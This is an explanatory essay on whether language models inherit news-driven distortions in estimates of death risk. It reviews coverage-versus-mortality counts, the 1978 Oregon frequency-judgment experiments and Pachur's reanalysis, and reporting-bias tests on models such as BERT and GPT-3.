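# Whether language models inherit media-driven distortions in estimates of risk

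## Base rates, news coverage and the gap between them

People often ask large language models about danger, such as how safe a flight is, what a symptom might mean or how common a crime is. The models learn from text that includes a great deal of journalism, and journalists report murders and terrorist attacks far more than their death tolls would suggest. A model could therefore pick up a distorted picture of what kills people, but it could also learn the true figures, since the text includes official death statistics too.

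Suicide kills more Americans than homicide. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), which draws on final federal data for 2024, lists 48,824 suicides and 20,162 homicides, or about 2.4 suicides for every homicide. Each count is a base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a stated population over a stated period (here, US residents in one calendar year). Media coverage is how much the news reports on a hazard, which researchers measure in articles, mentions or column space. A frequency judgment is a numerical estimate of how often something happens, such as a language model's answer that 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year.

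A model's answer about risk could reflect actual death rates, news coverage or popular belief. It might have learned the rates from government tables or pages that repeat them. If it follows coverage instead, it will rank the hazard with more stories as the deadlier one. It could also pick up people's guesses from forum posts and conversations in its training text. Asking whether homicide or suicide kills more people helps separate these possibilities, because suicide causes more deaths but homicide gets more coverage. Comparing heart disease with bee stings would not help, since heart disease kills more people and almost certainly gets more articles too. Even on homicide and suicide, a correct one-word answer is weak evidence that a model's estimates follow the actual rates. Public health writers often point out that suicides outnumber homicides, so a model could repeat that and still put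 homicides at twice their true number.

### How large the gap is

Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, published one of the largest recent counts of news coverage by cause of death in 2025. He took monthly US death counts for 14 causes from 1999 to 2020 and ran keyword searches for articles on the same causes in major American news outlets. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that the searches returned 823,406 articles. Isch's *Death in the news* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three deaths from homicide. Terrorism got 36 articles for every death.

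Multiplying 36 by 323 gives 11,628, so terrorism received roughly 11,600 times as many articles per death as heart disease. Homicide received about 108 times as many per death as heart disease, and terrorism about 108 times as many as homicide. The figure of 36 articles per terrorism death includes all articles on terrorism, many of which presumably concern plots, trials and airport security rather than individual victims.

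Press accounts of this work appear to misreport some percentages. Gardiner and Allan, writing for Isch's own school, put terrorism at 0.00008 percent of overall deaths. About three million Americans die each year, so that would mean two or three terrorism deaths a year and some fifty over the whole period, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 alone killed nearly 3,000 people. The figure is almost certainly a proportion mislabeled as a percentage, and the correct value is about 0.008 percent. That agrees with the 0.0078 percent in The Miami Student's *What's really killing us*, which covers 1999 to 2016. The same summary attributes 36 percent of overall deaths to heart disease. Heart disease caused 22 percent of deaths in 2024, so the 36 percent is probably its share of deaths from Isch's 14 causes.

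Isch also found that coverage of a given cause rises when that cause kills more people, but changes in deaths account for only about 2 percent of the changes in coverage. Mentions of Alzheimer's disease roughly tracked deaths from it, while mentions of cancer did not track cancer deaths. In a sample of 1,540 articles, those on sensational hazards often discussed policy remedies, while those on chronic illness focused on diet, exercise and other personal habits. A separate sentiment analysis found that the language about sensational hazards was more negative and more threatening. Someone who learned about risk from this coverage would get a distorted sense of how severe hazards are, as well as how many people they kill.

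Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares US deaths in 2023 with that year's coverage in three outlets with large audiences and different politics: the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It includes the twelve leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Together, these 15 causes account for 76 percent of US deaths. For each cause, the researchers divided its share of the articles by its share of the deaths, so a ratio of 1 means proportional coverage. In the *New York Times*, the ratio was 43 for homicide and just over 18,000 for terrorism. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage. Coverage in the three outlets was much more similar to each other's than to the death statistics, so political slant explains little of the pattern.

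Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, about 0.0007 percent of the 2.35 million deaths from the 15 causes. A ratio of 18,000 between its share of coverage and its share of deaths means that terrorism took up around 12 percent of the newspaper's coverage of these causes. That is a lot of coverage, but the ratio is so large mainly because terrorism caused so few deaths.

Acisu's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), the methods document for this comparison, counts deaths from federal death certificates, except for terrorism, where it uses the Global Terrorism Index. It takes articles from Media Cloud, an open database of online news, and counts only those that use terms for the cause more than once. This rule removed obituaries and other passing mentions, and often cut the total by half or more. Including articles with a single mention changed the shares only modestly,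 most of all for COVID-19. A collection of more than 200 national US news sources gave somewhat more space to cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less to terrorism, but otherwise resembled the three outlets. When Acisu compared coverage with worldwide deaths in 2021, homicide and terrorism still got far more than a proportional share, while malaria and tuberculosis got almost nothing.

These checks make it unlikely that the direction of the result is an artifact, but the exact multiples are less certain. The search terms for homicide include "assault", "execution" and "killing", which also appear in reports of wars. The terms for terrorism include "hostage", and articles about conflicts abroad count toward coverage even though the death figures include only American deaths. This must have raised the terrorism figure in the year of the Hamas attack on Israel.

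An older count suggests how much these multiples can vary. Owen (2019) describes a project by Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, who used the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* and found homicide over-represented about 31 times, terrorism over-represented about 3,900 times, and heart disease under-represented about tenfold. His figures and those of Our World in Data can be converted to Isch's scale by dividing one cause's over-representation by another's. A cause with *a* articles out of *A* and *d* deaths out of *D* has an over-representation of (*a*/*A*) ÷ (*d*/*D*), so the division cancels both totals and leaves the ratio of the two causes' articles per death.

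| Count | Years | Homicide, articles per death relative to heart disease | Terrorism, articles per death relative to heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, as described by Owen | 1999–2016 | about 310 | about 39,000 |
| Isch | 1999–2020 | about 110 | about 11,600 |
| Our World in Data, *New York Times* only | 2023 | about 450 | about 190,000 |

Shen's multiples are about three times Isch's for both hazards, which suggests that the choice of outlets and search terms explains the difference. Between Shen's count and the one for 2023, the multiple for homicide rises by less than half, while the multiple for terrorism rises almost fivefold, mostly because the number of terrorism deaths changed.

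Other comparisons of news coverage with deaths give mixed results. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, ranked underlying causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms instead of the diseases on death certificates. They found essentially no correlation (−0.02) between the rankings by deaths and by media mentions. Tobacco, responsible for nearly 16 percent of US deaths in 2017, got the fewest mentions, about a fifth as many as firearms. By contrast, *Comparing frequency of online news coverage, worldwide mortality, and perceived risk* reports that online coverage did correlate with worldwide mortality for specific diseases and injuries. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, matched 27,441 articles to 470 natural disasters and terrorist attacks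 in early 2020 and found that death counts were among the strongest predictors of coverage. There were large exceptions, such as the Taal volcano in the Philippines, which killed one person and drew 2,617 articles, nearly as many as the 2,723 about Cyclone Amphan, which killed 90 people in India. The number of stories therefore gives some indication of which of two storms was worse, but very little of whether storms kill more people than strokes.

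### Why the gap is not in itself a fault

Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day. Our World in Data points out that a headline saying so would never change, whereas each murder or plane crash has its own story and victims. Journalists report what has changed or what stands out. UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) argues that the news has to be a distorted representation of reality because nothing unusual is happening in most places at most times. A newspaper that printed stories in proportion to deaths would give more than half of its coverage of these causes to heart disease and cancer, and few people would read it.

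News outlets also have reasons to cover a hazard other than the number of people it kills. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, whom Owen quotes, notes that information can prevent deaths, for instance when an article on symptoms prompts someone to see a doctor. Readers also have a legitimate interest in the questions of guilt and policing that a murder raises. Critics accept part of this but still want coverage to change. Isch argues that newsrooms should give more attention to the chronic diseases that cause most deaths, and Our World in Data would prefer coverage that was less skewed, though not an exact match for the causes of death.

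Whatever newspapers ought to print, risk estimates go wrong when someone treats the number of stories about each cause of death as if it reflected the number of deaths. A reader who knows how editors choose stories can correct for this. The articles in a language model's training text don't state how editors chose them, but that text also includes many explanations of how news works, along with the death tables themselves. Most kinds of writing, not only journalism, mention the unusual more often than the ordinary, a tendency that researchers call reporting bias.

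### Why a base rate is less simple than it looks

To say that a model is wrong about a risk, a tester needs the right number, and there is often more than one. Suicide kills more Americans than homicide overall, but the order reverses among Black Americans. The Violence Policy Center's *Black Homicide Victimization in the United States*, an advocacy group's report based on federal mortality data, counts 10,533 Black homicide victims in 2024, against 3,984 Black suicides in the American Association of Suicidology figures. Among white Americans, suicides outnumber homicides by almost five to one. The ratio of suicides to homicides is about 2.4 to one for both men and women, although men die far more often of both causes.

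The relative risks of suicide and homicide also change with age. In the CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*, homicide is among the top four causes for children aged one to nine, and suicide is not in the top ten. At 15 to 24 the two are close, with 5,915 suicides and 4,759 homicides. At 45 to 54, suicides outnumber homicides three to one. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give provisional 2025 death rates from all causes that range from 14.0 per 100,000 among children aged 5 to 14 to 12,787.5 among people aged 85 and over, so a national average describes neither group. A base rate depends on its reference class, which is the set of past cases it is taken from, and a user who asks "how likely am I to die of this?" usually hasn't specified one.

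Risk also depends on exposure, and a rate per head of population averages over people who face a hazard and people who do not. If ten people in a million die each year in some sport, and one person in ten plays it, the rate is a hundred in a million among players and zero among everyone else. Tobacco's 16 percent share of deaths is accurate for the country as a whole but a poor guide for someone who has never smoked. Two forms of travel can also rank differently by deaths per trip, per mile and per hour, and each ranking is correct for a different question.

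In *Deaths*, the federal report on leading causes for 2023, Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin (2025) warn that a ranking of causes of death depends on the list of causes and the ranking rules. Lung cancer would rank sixth and motor vehicle accidents 13th if they were listed separately, but the official list includes them under cancer and accidents. Our World in Data at first counted overdose deaths twice, because the official category of accidents already included them. Age-adjusted rates also depend on the choice of a standard population, so Tejada-Vera and colleagues say that nobody should use them to rank causes. A cause's rank can also change when its number of deaths barely changes. Suicide fell from tenth place in 2024 to eleventh in 2025 with only 35 fewer deaths, as influenza and pneumonia rose from eleventh to eighth.

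Base rates also depend on the year. Counts for common causes of death change little from one year to the next. Ahmad and colleagues count 48,789 suicides in 2025, almost the same as the year before. Homicide counts change faster. Campbell, in *2025 U.S. Top Causes of Death by Age Group, Preliminary*, finds a fall of about 14 percent from 2024 to 2025, which would raise the ratio of suicides to homicides from 2.4 to about 2.8. A model whose training text ends a year or two early will be slightly out of date on such a figure, for reasons unrelated to news coverage.

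Hazards whose deaths come in rare, large events are much harder to estimate. One such hazard might kill 15 people in an ordinary year and 3,000 in one year out of every 25, an average of about 134 a year. An observer who judges it by a single year picked at random has a 24 in 25 chance of seeing 15 deaths and underestimating the average about ninefold. In the remaining case, the observer sees 3,000 deaths and overestimates it more than twentyfold.

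Terrorism's over-representation in US news depends heavily on whether the data include 2001. Terrorism caused about 0.0078 percent of US deaths from 1999 to 2016 and about 0.0007 percent in 2023, though the two shares are based on slightly different lists of causes. Multiplying the earlier share by Shen's ratio of 3,900 suggests that terrorism then received about 30 percent of coverage, compared with about 12 percent of *New York Times* coverage in 2023. Its share of coverage fell by more than half, but its share of deaths fell by more than nine-tenths, so its over-representation rose from 3,900 to 18,000. Isch's figure of 36 articles per death also depends on the September 11 attacks, which caused most of the deaths in his data. The figure would be many times higher if his data began in 2002.

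Pandemics pose the same problem on a larger scale. A record of American deaths that stopped in 2019 would contain none from COVID-19, which was a major cause of death from 2020 to 2022 and had dropped to fifteenth place by 2024, with 31,426 deaths. If a hazard's worst case is missing from the record, even an average over many years will be too low, and an estimate has to rest partly on reasoning about what could happen. Some of the attention that journalists give to terrorism may reflect the possibility of a worse attack, which a count of last year's deaths leaves out. If a model estimates 150 American terrorism deaths a year, the figure may reflect the volume of news coverage or an average over two decades. Asking about a specific year makes it possible to tell which.

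## Whether people's risk judgments follow the news

Most claims that the news distorts people's sense of risk go back to one set of experiments in Oregon in the mid-1970s. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often Americans died of 41 causes, from botulism and tornadoes to stroke and heart disease. The results became a standard example in psychology textbooks and are the obvious comparison for a language model. A recent reanalysis has cast doubt on the findings about the news.

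### The Oregon experiments

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year and estimated how many times more likely it was. They could usually pick the deadlier cause if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students chose it. Suicide killed more people than homicide then, as it does now, but only 32 percent of the students and 30 percent of the League members chose it.

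Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows typical estimates (geometric means) from the students given the motor vehicle figure.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate | Estimate relative to the fitted curve |
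|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 1.42 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.77 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 1.70 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in these answers. One was compression, the tendency to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, whatever the kind of event. The estimate for botulism was about 190 times too high, and the one for heart disease was about 28 times too low. This group switched from overestimating to underestimating at around 800 deaths a year.

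The other bias was a tendency to misjudge particular causes. The researchers measured it by fitting a curve that captured the compression and checking how far the estimate for each cause lay above or below it (last column of the table). The students' estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicts for a cause with that many deaths, while their estimate for diabetes was about a third of the prediction. The two groups of students had similar deviations from their curves (correlation 0.91), so these errors were not random.

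When later writers say that people overestimate homicide, they usually mean that the estimates lie above this curve. The students' homicide estimates were less than half the actual number of deaths. The category "all accidents" lay furthest above the curve, but it was one of the causes the students estimated most accurately.

Compression can arise without news coverage. Students who had heard the figure of 50,000 gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes, which suggests that they started from the number they knew and didn't adjust far enough. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) describes another explanation, regression toward the mean. People with only a vague idea of how often something kills will guess a number typical of causes of death in general, which is too high for the rarest causes, such as botulism, and too low for the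 most common ones. This may be a sensible strategy, since guessing near the middle keeps errors small when people know little.

### How the news came into it

To see whether coverage could explain the errors about particular causes, the researchers read the local daily newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, for 184 days in 1975. They counted the deaths it reported and measured the space it gave them. Nineteen of the 41 causes never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide was 23 percent less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it roughly 15 times as much space. A 1979 companion study by two members of the team, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, reported about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*.

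Students tended to place causes that got more coverage too high. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with the two groups' departures from their curves. A few causes probably account for much of this correlation. The categories "all accidents" and "motor vehicle accidents" had the most reported deaths and lay furthest above the curves, and they overlap, since motor vehicles caused about half of all accidental deaths. One group had also been given the motor vehicle figure and did not have to estimate it.

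Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the link with the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed in 1973. People who use this heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A newspaper reader remembers many murders and few deaths from diabetes, so murder seems more common. On this account, coverage affects estimates through memory, and a vivid death affects them more than an undramatic one even if the newspaper reports both.

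The experiments did not test this explanation directly. Hertwig and colleagues point out that researchers usually used the availability heuristic to explain results after the fact, and that it could describe two different processes. A person might count the cases they can remember, or might go by how easy remembering feels. Tversky and Kahneman's own example, which doesn't involve the news, was someone who judges the risk of a heart attack by recalling cases among acquaintances. Of the processes Hertwig and colleagues compared, the two that best predicted people's answers were counting deaths among people they knew and relying on a roughly accurate sense of frequency that regresses toward the mean. A measure of ease based on how often the name of each risk appeared in print predicted them less well.

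The Oregon team also tried to remove the bias with a warning. They told 30 students that people judge these frequencies by what they can imagine or remember, or have seen in the news, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. Another 22 students got no warning. Across 31 pairs of causes, the warned students did best on 10, the unwarned on 12 and the students from the first experiment on 9. In a second attempt, the researchers showed students 19 badly misjudged pairs with the earlier average answers and asked for more accurate answers. The warned students improved on the earlier answer 53.8 percent of the time, and the unwarned students 52.4 percent.

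Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that telling people about the bias was not enough and that the judgment task might have to change. But the students may have believed the warning without knowing which causes the news exaggerated, or by how much. Or they may not have been relying on the news, in which case a warning to discount it would have had nothing to correct.

### Pachur's reanalysis

The 1978 paper listed dramatic causes above the curve and undramatic ones below it, but the researchers never tested whether the two kinds differed reliably. Thorsten Pachur, a psychologist at the Technical University of Munich, did so in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024). He also looked for replications, searching 816 articles for studies that had measured both frequency judgments and media coverage for at least 20 of the 41 causes. He found only two, both of which he had co-authored.

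With the original, he now had three datasets. Lichtenstein and colleagues had 74 participants. Hertwig and colleagues had asked 45 people about deaths in Germany and counted how often German newspapers mentioned each cause. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, had asked 85 students in Basel about deaths in Switzerland. The students also reported how many cases of each cause they could recall from the media, including films and novels, and how many among people they knew.

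Pachur classed 22 causes as dramatic, such as homicide, tornadoes and lung cancer, and 17 as nondramatic, such as diabetes, stroke and appendicitis. He based the classification on remarks in the 1978 paper and in Combs and Slovic's study. He left out suicide and the category of pregnancy, abortion and childbirth because he found no relevant remarks about them. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic each cause seemed, and their ratings mostly agreed with his classification (correlation 0.70).

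Some of those remarks describe the results he was testing. Heart disease and diabetes count as nondramatic because the 1978 team called the causes that students had underestimated "undramatic, quiet killers". This makes a difference easier to find in the 1978 data than in the later studies. The Americans' ratings do not have this problem and gave similar results.

Pachur then compared each cause's position in three lists, ordered by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates. If a cause is in place *r* out of *N*, counting up from the lowest, its relative rank is (*r* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1), from 0 to 1. In the Swiss data, for example, homicide was the 15th deadliest of the 41 causes, which is 27th from the bottom, so its actual rank was 26 ÷ 40, or 0.65. It came fourth in the number of cases students recalled from the media, for a media rank of 0.925, which is 0.275 too high. In the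 students' estimates, it tied with five other causes for places 14 to 19, for a judgment rank of about 0.61, slightly below its actual rank. Pachur and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the students had put homicide eighth, apparently because they counted each group of tied causes as a single place.

Pachur used regression across all the causes to test whether dramatic ones ranked higher in coverage and in people's estimates than their actual rank would predict. He measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, in this case one that includes how dramatic a cause is and one that leaves it out. A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely under the model that includes drama, and a factor of one-eighth means the reverse. Pachur treats values from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence for an effect, 10 to 30 as strong and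 above 30 as very strong. Values between one-third and 3 are inconclusive. Values below one-third are evidence that there is no effect, which becomes strong below one-tenth and very strong below one-thirtieth. An ordinary significance test could not have provided evidence of no effect, because a nonsignificant result may just mean that there were too few data.

| | Effect of a cause being dramatic (*b*) | Bayes factor |
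|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all three datasets | 0.256 | about 2,430 |
| Judgments, all three datasets | 0.032 | 0.137 |
| Judgments, US (1978) | positive | 8.2 |
| Judgments, Germany (2005) | no clear difference | 0.217 |
| Judgments, Switzerland (2012) | no clear difference | 0.217 |

An effect of 0.256 means that the media moved dramatic causes about ten places up the list of 41, compared with nondramatic ones. People's estimates moved them up only about one place, and the Bayes factor of 0.137 is moderate evidence of no real difference. The original finding about judgments held up in the 1978 data but not in either of the later datasets.

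Pachur also tested whether media rank predicted people's estimates after accounting for actual deaths and deaths among people they knew. It did in the 1978 data but not in the other two datasets. Across all three, the Bayes factor was 0.17. He calls this strong evidence against a link, but it is only moderate on his own scale, where strong evidence requires a value below 0.1. Deaths in people's own social circles predicted their estimates in every dataset, with an overall Bayes factor of about 120.

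He infers that people consider where their memories come from and give less weight to the news. This would make sense, because in all three datasets the ranking of causes by deaths in participants' social circles was closer to the actual ranking than the media's was. Social circles are small samples, but they aren't selected by cause of death the way news stories are.

### How much the reanalysis settles

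Pachur's results are good evidence that people don't simply repeat the proportions they see in the news, but weaker evidence that the news has no effect on their estimates. Pachur calls ranks a conservative measure, because a cause can be badly misjudged without changing rank. With heart disease at 738,000 deaths and all cancer at 328,000, someone could halve the figure for heart disease and still have both in the right order. He preferred ranks partly because a logarithmic scale would have excluded causes with zero deaths or zero mentions.

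There are also few studies, and they all use versions of the same list of causes. Pachur found eight more datasets that recorded people's estimates but not media coverage. When he added them, the overall Bayes factor for his dramatic and nondramatic classes rose from 0.137 to 0.397, and the one for the Americans' ratings came to 0.671. Both of these new values are inconclusive. With the ratings, people even showed a small tendency to place dramatic causes too high, and its 95 percent interval excluded zero. TUM's press release, *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), describes the wider set of studies as confirming his conclusion again, which is more than those figures support.

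The difference between suicide and homicide was also much easier for the Swiss students to notice than for the Oregon students. In the Swiss data, suicide killed 20 times as many people as homicide, compared with 1.3 times as many in the Oregon data. The Swiss students recalled about 13 times as many homicides as suicides from the media, yet their typical estimate for suicide was six times their estimate for homicide, so coverage clearly did not determine which cause they ranked higher. But they still underestimated the difference. Compression alone would have that effect, and so would some influence from the news.

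The evidence about social circles also has limits. It is correlational, so it does not prove that the deaths people recall influence their estimates. Most people also know nobody who died in a flood or a fire. In the Swiss study, personal experience favored one cause over the other in only 29 percent of the pairs. Students chose the deadlier cause in 75 percent of those pairs and 61 percent of the rest. Personal experience is therefore least useful for rare hazards, which are often the ones the news exaggerates most.

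### Estimates and fears

Coverage could still change how people feel about a hazard. Risk perception, or how dangerous something seems to a person, can differ from a frequency judgment. Pachur and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest yearly deaths of any hazard on the list, but rated it the riskiest. They cared about more than the number of deaths, and the possibility of a disaster seems to have mattered a great deal.

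The Swiss students' answers showed a similar split. Deaths among people they knew were the best predictor of their frequency estimates. The dread a cause aroused was the best predictor of how much they thought the government should spend to prevent one death from it. A test limited to death counts could therefore miss an effect of the news on what people fear or want the government to do.

In *Apocalypse now or later?*, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) surveyed 397 Italians about the possibility of a nuclear world war. The surveys took place in March, May and July 2022, during the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The researchers also collected headlines from 22 Italian news outlets over the two weeks before each survey. The number of headlines about the war fell from 921 to 355 and then to 127. Words expressing fear were about twice as common in March as in the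 later periods.

People's worry followed the emotional tone of the headlines, while the probability they gave to nuclear war fell steadily along with the number of headlines. The second result doesn't fit the idea that news affects feelings but not estimates. However, participants rated the probability on a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", so they didn't have to give a numerical probability. Official nuclear threats also became less frequent over the same months, and people may have been responding sensibly to the events reported in the news. With only three surveys, Lauriola and colleagues could not separate the effect of the coverage from that of the events.

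People also can't judge the risk of nuclear war from personal experience, since almost nobody alive has lost someone to a nuclear weapon. If people usually rely on deaths they know about personally, the news may have more influence on how they judge hazards like this one. Studies of more familiar hazards give mixed results. Pachur cites one in which differences in risk perception between Americans and Hungarians matched differences in their media, and another that followed people over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

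### People as a benchmark for language models

These findings make "as biased as humans" a poor standard for a language model. A model that placed homicide above suicide would resemble the Oregon participants but not the Swiss students. Anyone comparing a model with people has to specify which people, and whether they were giving a number or a sense of danger. Compression is a safer point of comparison because it appears in many kinds of frequency judgment, including ones unrelated to the news.

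Even if Pachur is right about people, his explanation does not apply to models. The Swiss students could recall an average of 1.8 deaths from heart disease among people they knew and only 0.2 homicides, although they remembered far more homicides than heart disease deaths from the media. A model has no social circle to compare with what it has read. Its training text includes many accounts of the deaths of relatives and friends, but these come from people who chose to write about a death, so the deaths may not be typical. The official death statistics in the same text could correct the model's estimates more precisely than any social circle could, but experiments on people cannot show whether they do.

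## How written accounts of hazards could shape a model's estimates

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Embers of autoregression* how training changes them. At each point in a passage of text, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this over a vast amount of internet text.

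Suppose one passage reads "In 2024, 20,162 Americans died by homicide." Training on it makes "20,162" a more likely continuation of the words before it. Other passages may say "about 20,000", give a wrong figure, or describe a murder without giving a total. When a user later asks how many homicides occur in the United States each year, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and its answer comes from the likely ones. This process doesn't involve counting deaths, but the answer will be accurate if writers mostly put accurate figures in that kind of sentence.

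This kind of training can affect answers even to questions where probability should not matter. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent of the time when it was unlikely. It also miscounted when the right answer was 29, which appears in text much less often than 30. The same tendency could push a model's estimates of deaths toward round or familiar numbers, regardless of news coverage.

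### Four routes to a figure

A model could learn how often its training text mentions a hazard, but that alone does not produce an estimate, because a word can be common without being linked to a large number. However, articles about crime often use phrases like "soaring" or "a wave of killings", and a model with no better information might answer a question about homicide with a number that fits such language. This is the most direct of the four routes from media distortion to a model's estimates.

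A model could also memorize published statistics. Government tables, encyclopedias and health charities repeat the same death counts, and each repetition makes a model more likely to give them. Memorizing these counts corrects the distortion, and news coverage may help, since articles about murder often quote the annual total. A model might then have a more accurate figure for homicide than for an obscure disease that kills as many people. Memorized figures can still be out of date or cover a different population from the one the user has in mind.

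A model that hasn't memorized a figure may be able to infer it from related facts. For example, about three million Americans die each year, and heart disease causes 22 percent of those deaths, or about 660,000. News stories also contain useful evidence. A report of a town's first murder in nine years adds one more murder to the training text, but it also implies that murders there are rare. Inference corrects the distortion if it starts from facts like these, but passes it on if the model extrapolates from the individual cases that journalists chose to describe.

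Finally, many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The model then uses the retrieved pages as well as the question to predict its answer, without any change to its parameters. A table of death rates can correct the distortion, but this week's reports of a terrorist attack may be more lopsided than the average of many years' coverage in the training text.

### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, defined reporting bias as the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" together appeared only 1.9 million times.

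How often something appears in writing may not match how often it happens, for two reasons. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, such as the fact that a neighbor was breathing all day. They also choose subjects that interest people, whether or not those subjects are common. The result varies by genre, so an encyclopedia will over-report different things than a tabloid.

Their figures on crashes show the effect for a set of hazards. The last column divides mentions by crashes.

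| Vehicle | US crashes in one year | Mentions of such crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed over a thousand times as often. The text also covers foreign, old and fictional crashes, which probably explains some of the mismatch by inflating the figure for airplanes most.

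Gordon and Van Durme also describe how a reader could infer ordinary facts that text seldom states. From "Both my legs hurt", a reader can infer that people have two legs, and from "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", that people in such crashes often are hurt. The programs they were writing about, which extracted facts from sentences, could make only limited use of these hints. Language models might do better, because they learn from the whole context in which a word appears.

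### Tests on language models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the probabilities of different verbs with how often people do those things, according to US statistics. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.94 for word counts from Google's collection of web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

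The models did better than the word counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT's most likely completion of "The person is ___" was "killed". RoBERTa overestimated newsworthy events such as murders and arrests.

Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplified the bias in their training text. Their evidence for exaggeration is stronger than their evidence for amplification, because Google's counts did not come from the models' training text. They suggest that BERT overestimated dying because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. They also note that these scores are not frequency estimates, though researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

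Two years later, much larger models gave a different result on a simpler question. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked models for the typical color of 521 objects. Color is a good test of reporting bias because people rarely mention the obvious color. For example, "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana". Picking the color that appears most often next to the object's name gives the right answer 36 percent of the time, and the best small models did about as well. The largest version of Google's PaLM reached 65 percent. These results are for prompts with five worked examples.

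| Approximate parameters in GPT-3 | Correct color | Correlation with people's answers | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 21% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 29% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 42% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 175 billion | 63% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As the models grew, their answers at first came closer to both people's judgments and the word counts. At the largest size, agreement with people kept rising while agreement with the counts leveled off. For objects with a single typical color, the largest GPT-3 was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the word counts.

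Liu and colleagues point out that the larger models may have memorized longer passages that state the usual color. The models may also have learned that writers don't put unusual colors after the word "most", which appeared in the prompt. Either explanation would be encouraging for estimates of risk, because writers state facts about risk more explicitly. They are more likely to write that heart disease is the leading cause of death than that most bananas are yellow.

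Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that five models distinguished possible events from impossible ones better than likely events from unlikely ones. They gave each model pairs of sentences and checked which one it made more probable. The models assigned a higher probability to possible events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" over "The laptop bought the teacher", in about 96 percent of pairs. They assigned a higher probability to likely events, such as a nanny tutoring a boy over the boy tutoring the nanny, in only 78 percent of pairs. People scored 100 percent on the first kind of pair and 95 percent on the second. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

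Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation for why language models distinguish impossible events from possible ones better than unlikely events from likely ones. People write a great deal about unlikely events but hardly ever about impossible ones, so impossible events are much easier to tell apart from the rest in text. Another explanation is that verbs such as "buy" need a living subject, which is easy to learn from text. All causes of death are possible, so comparing how likely they are resembles the harder task.

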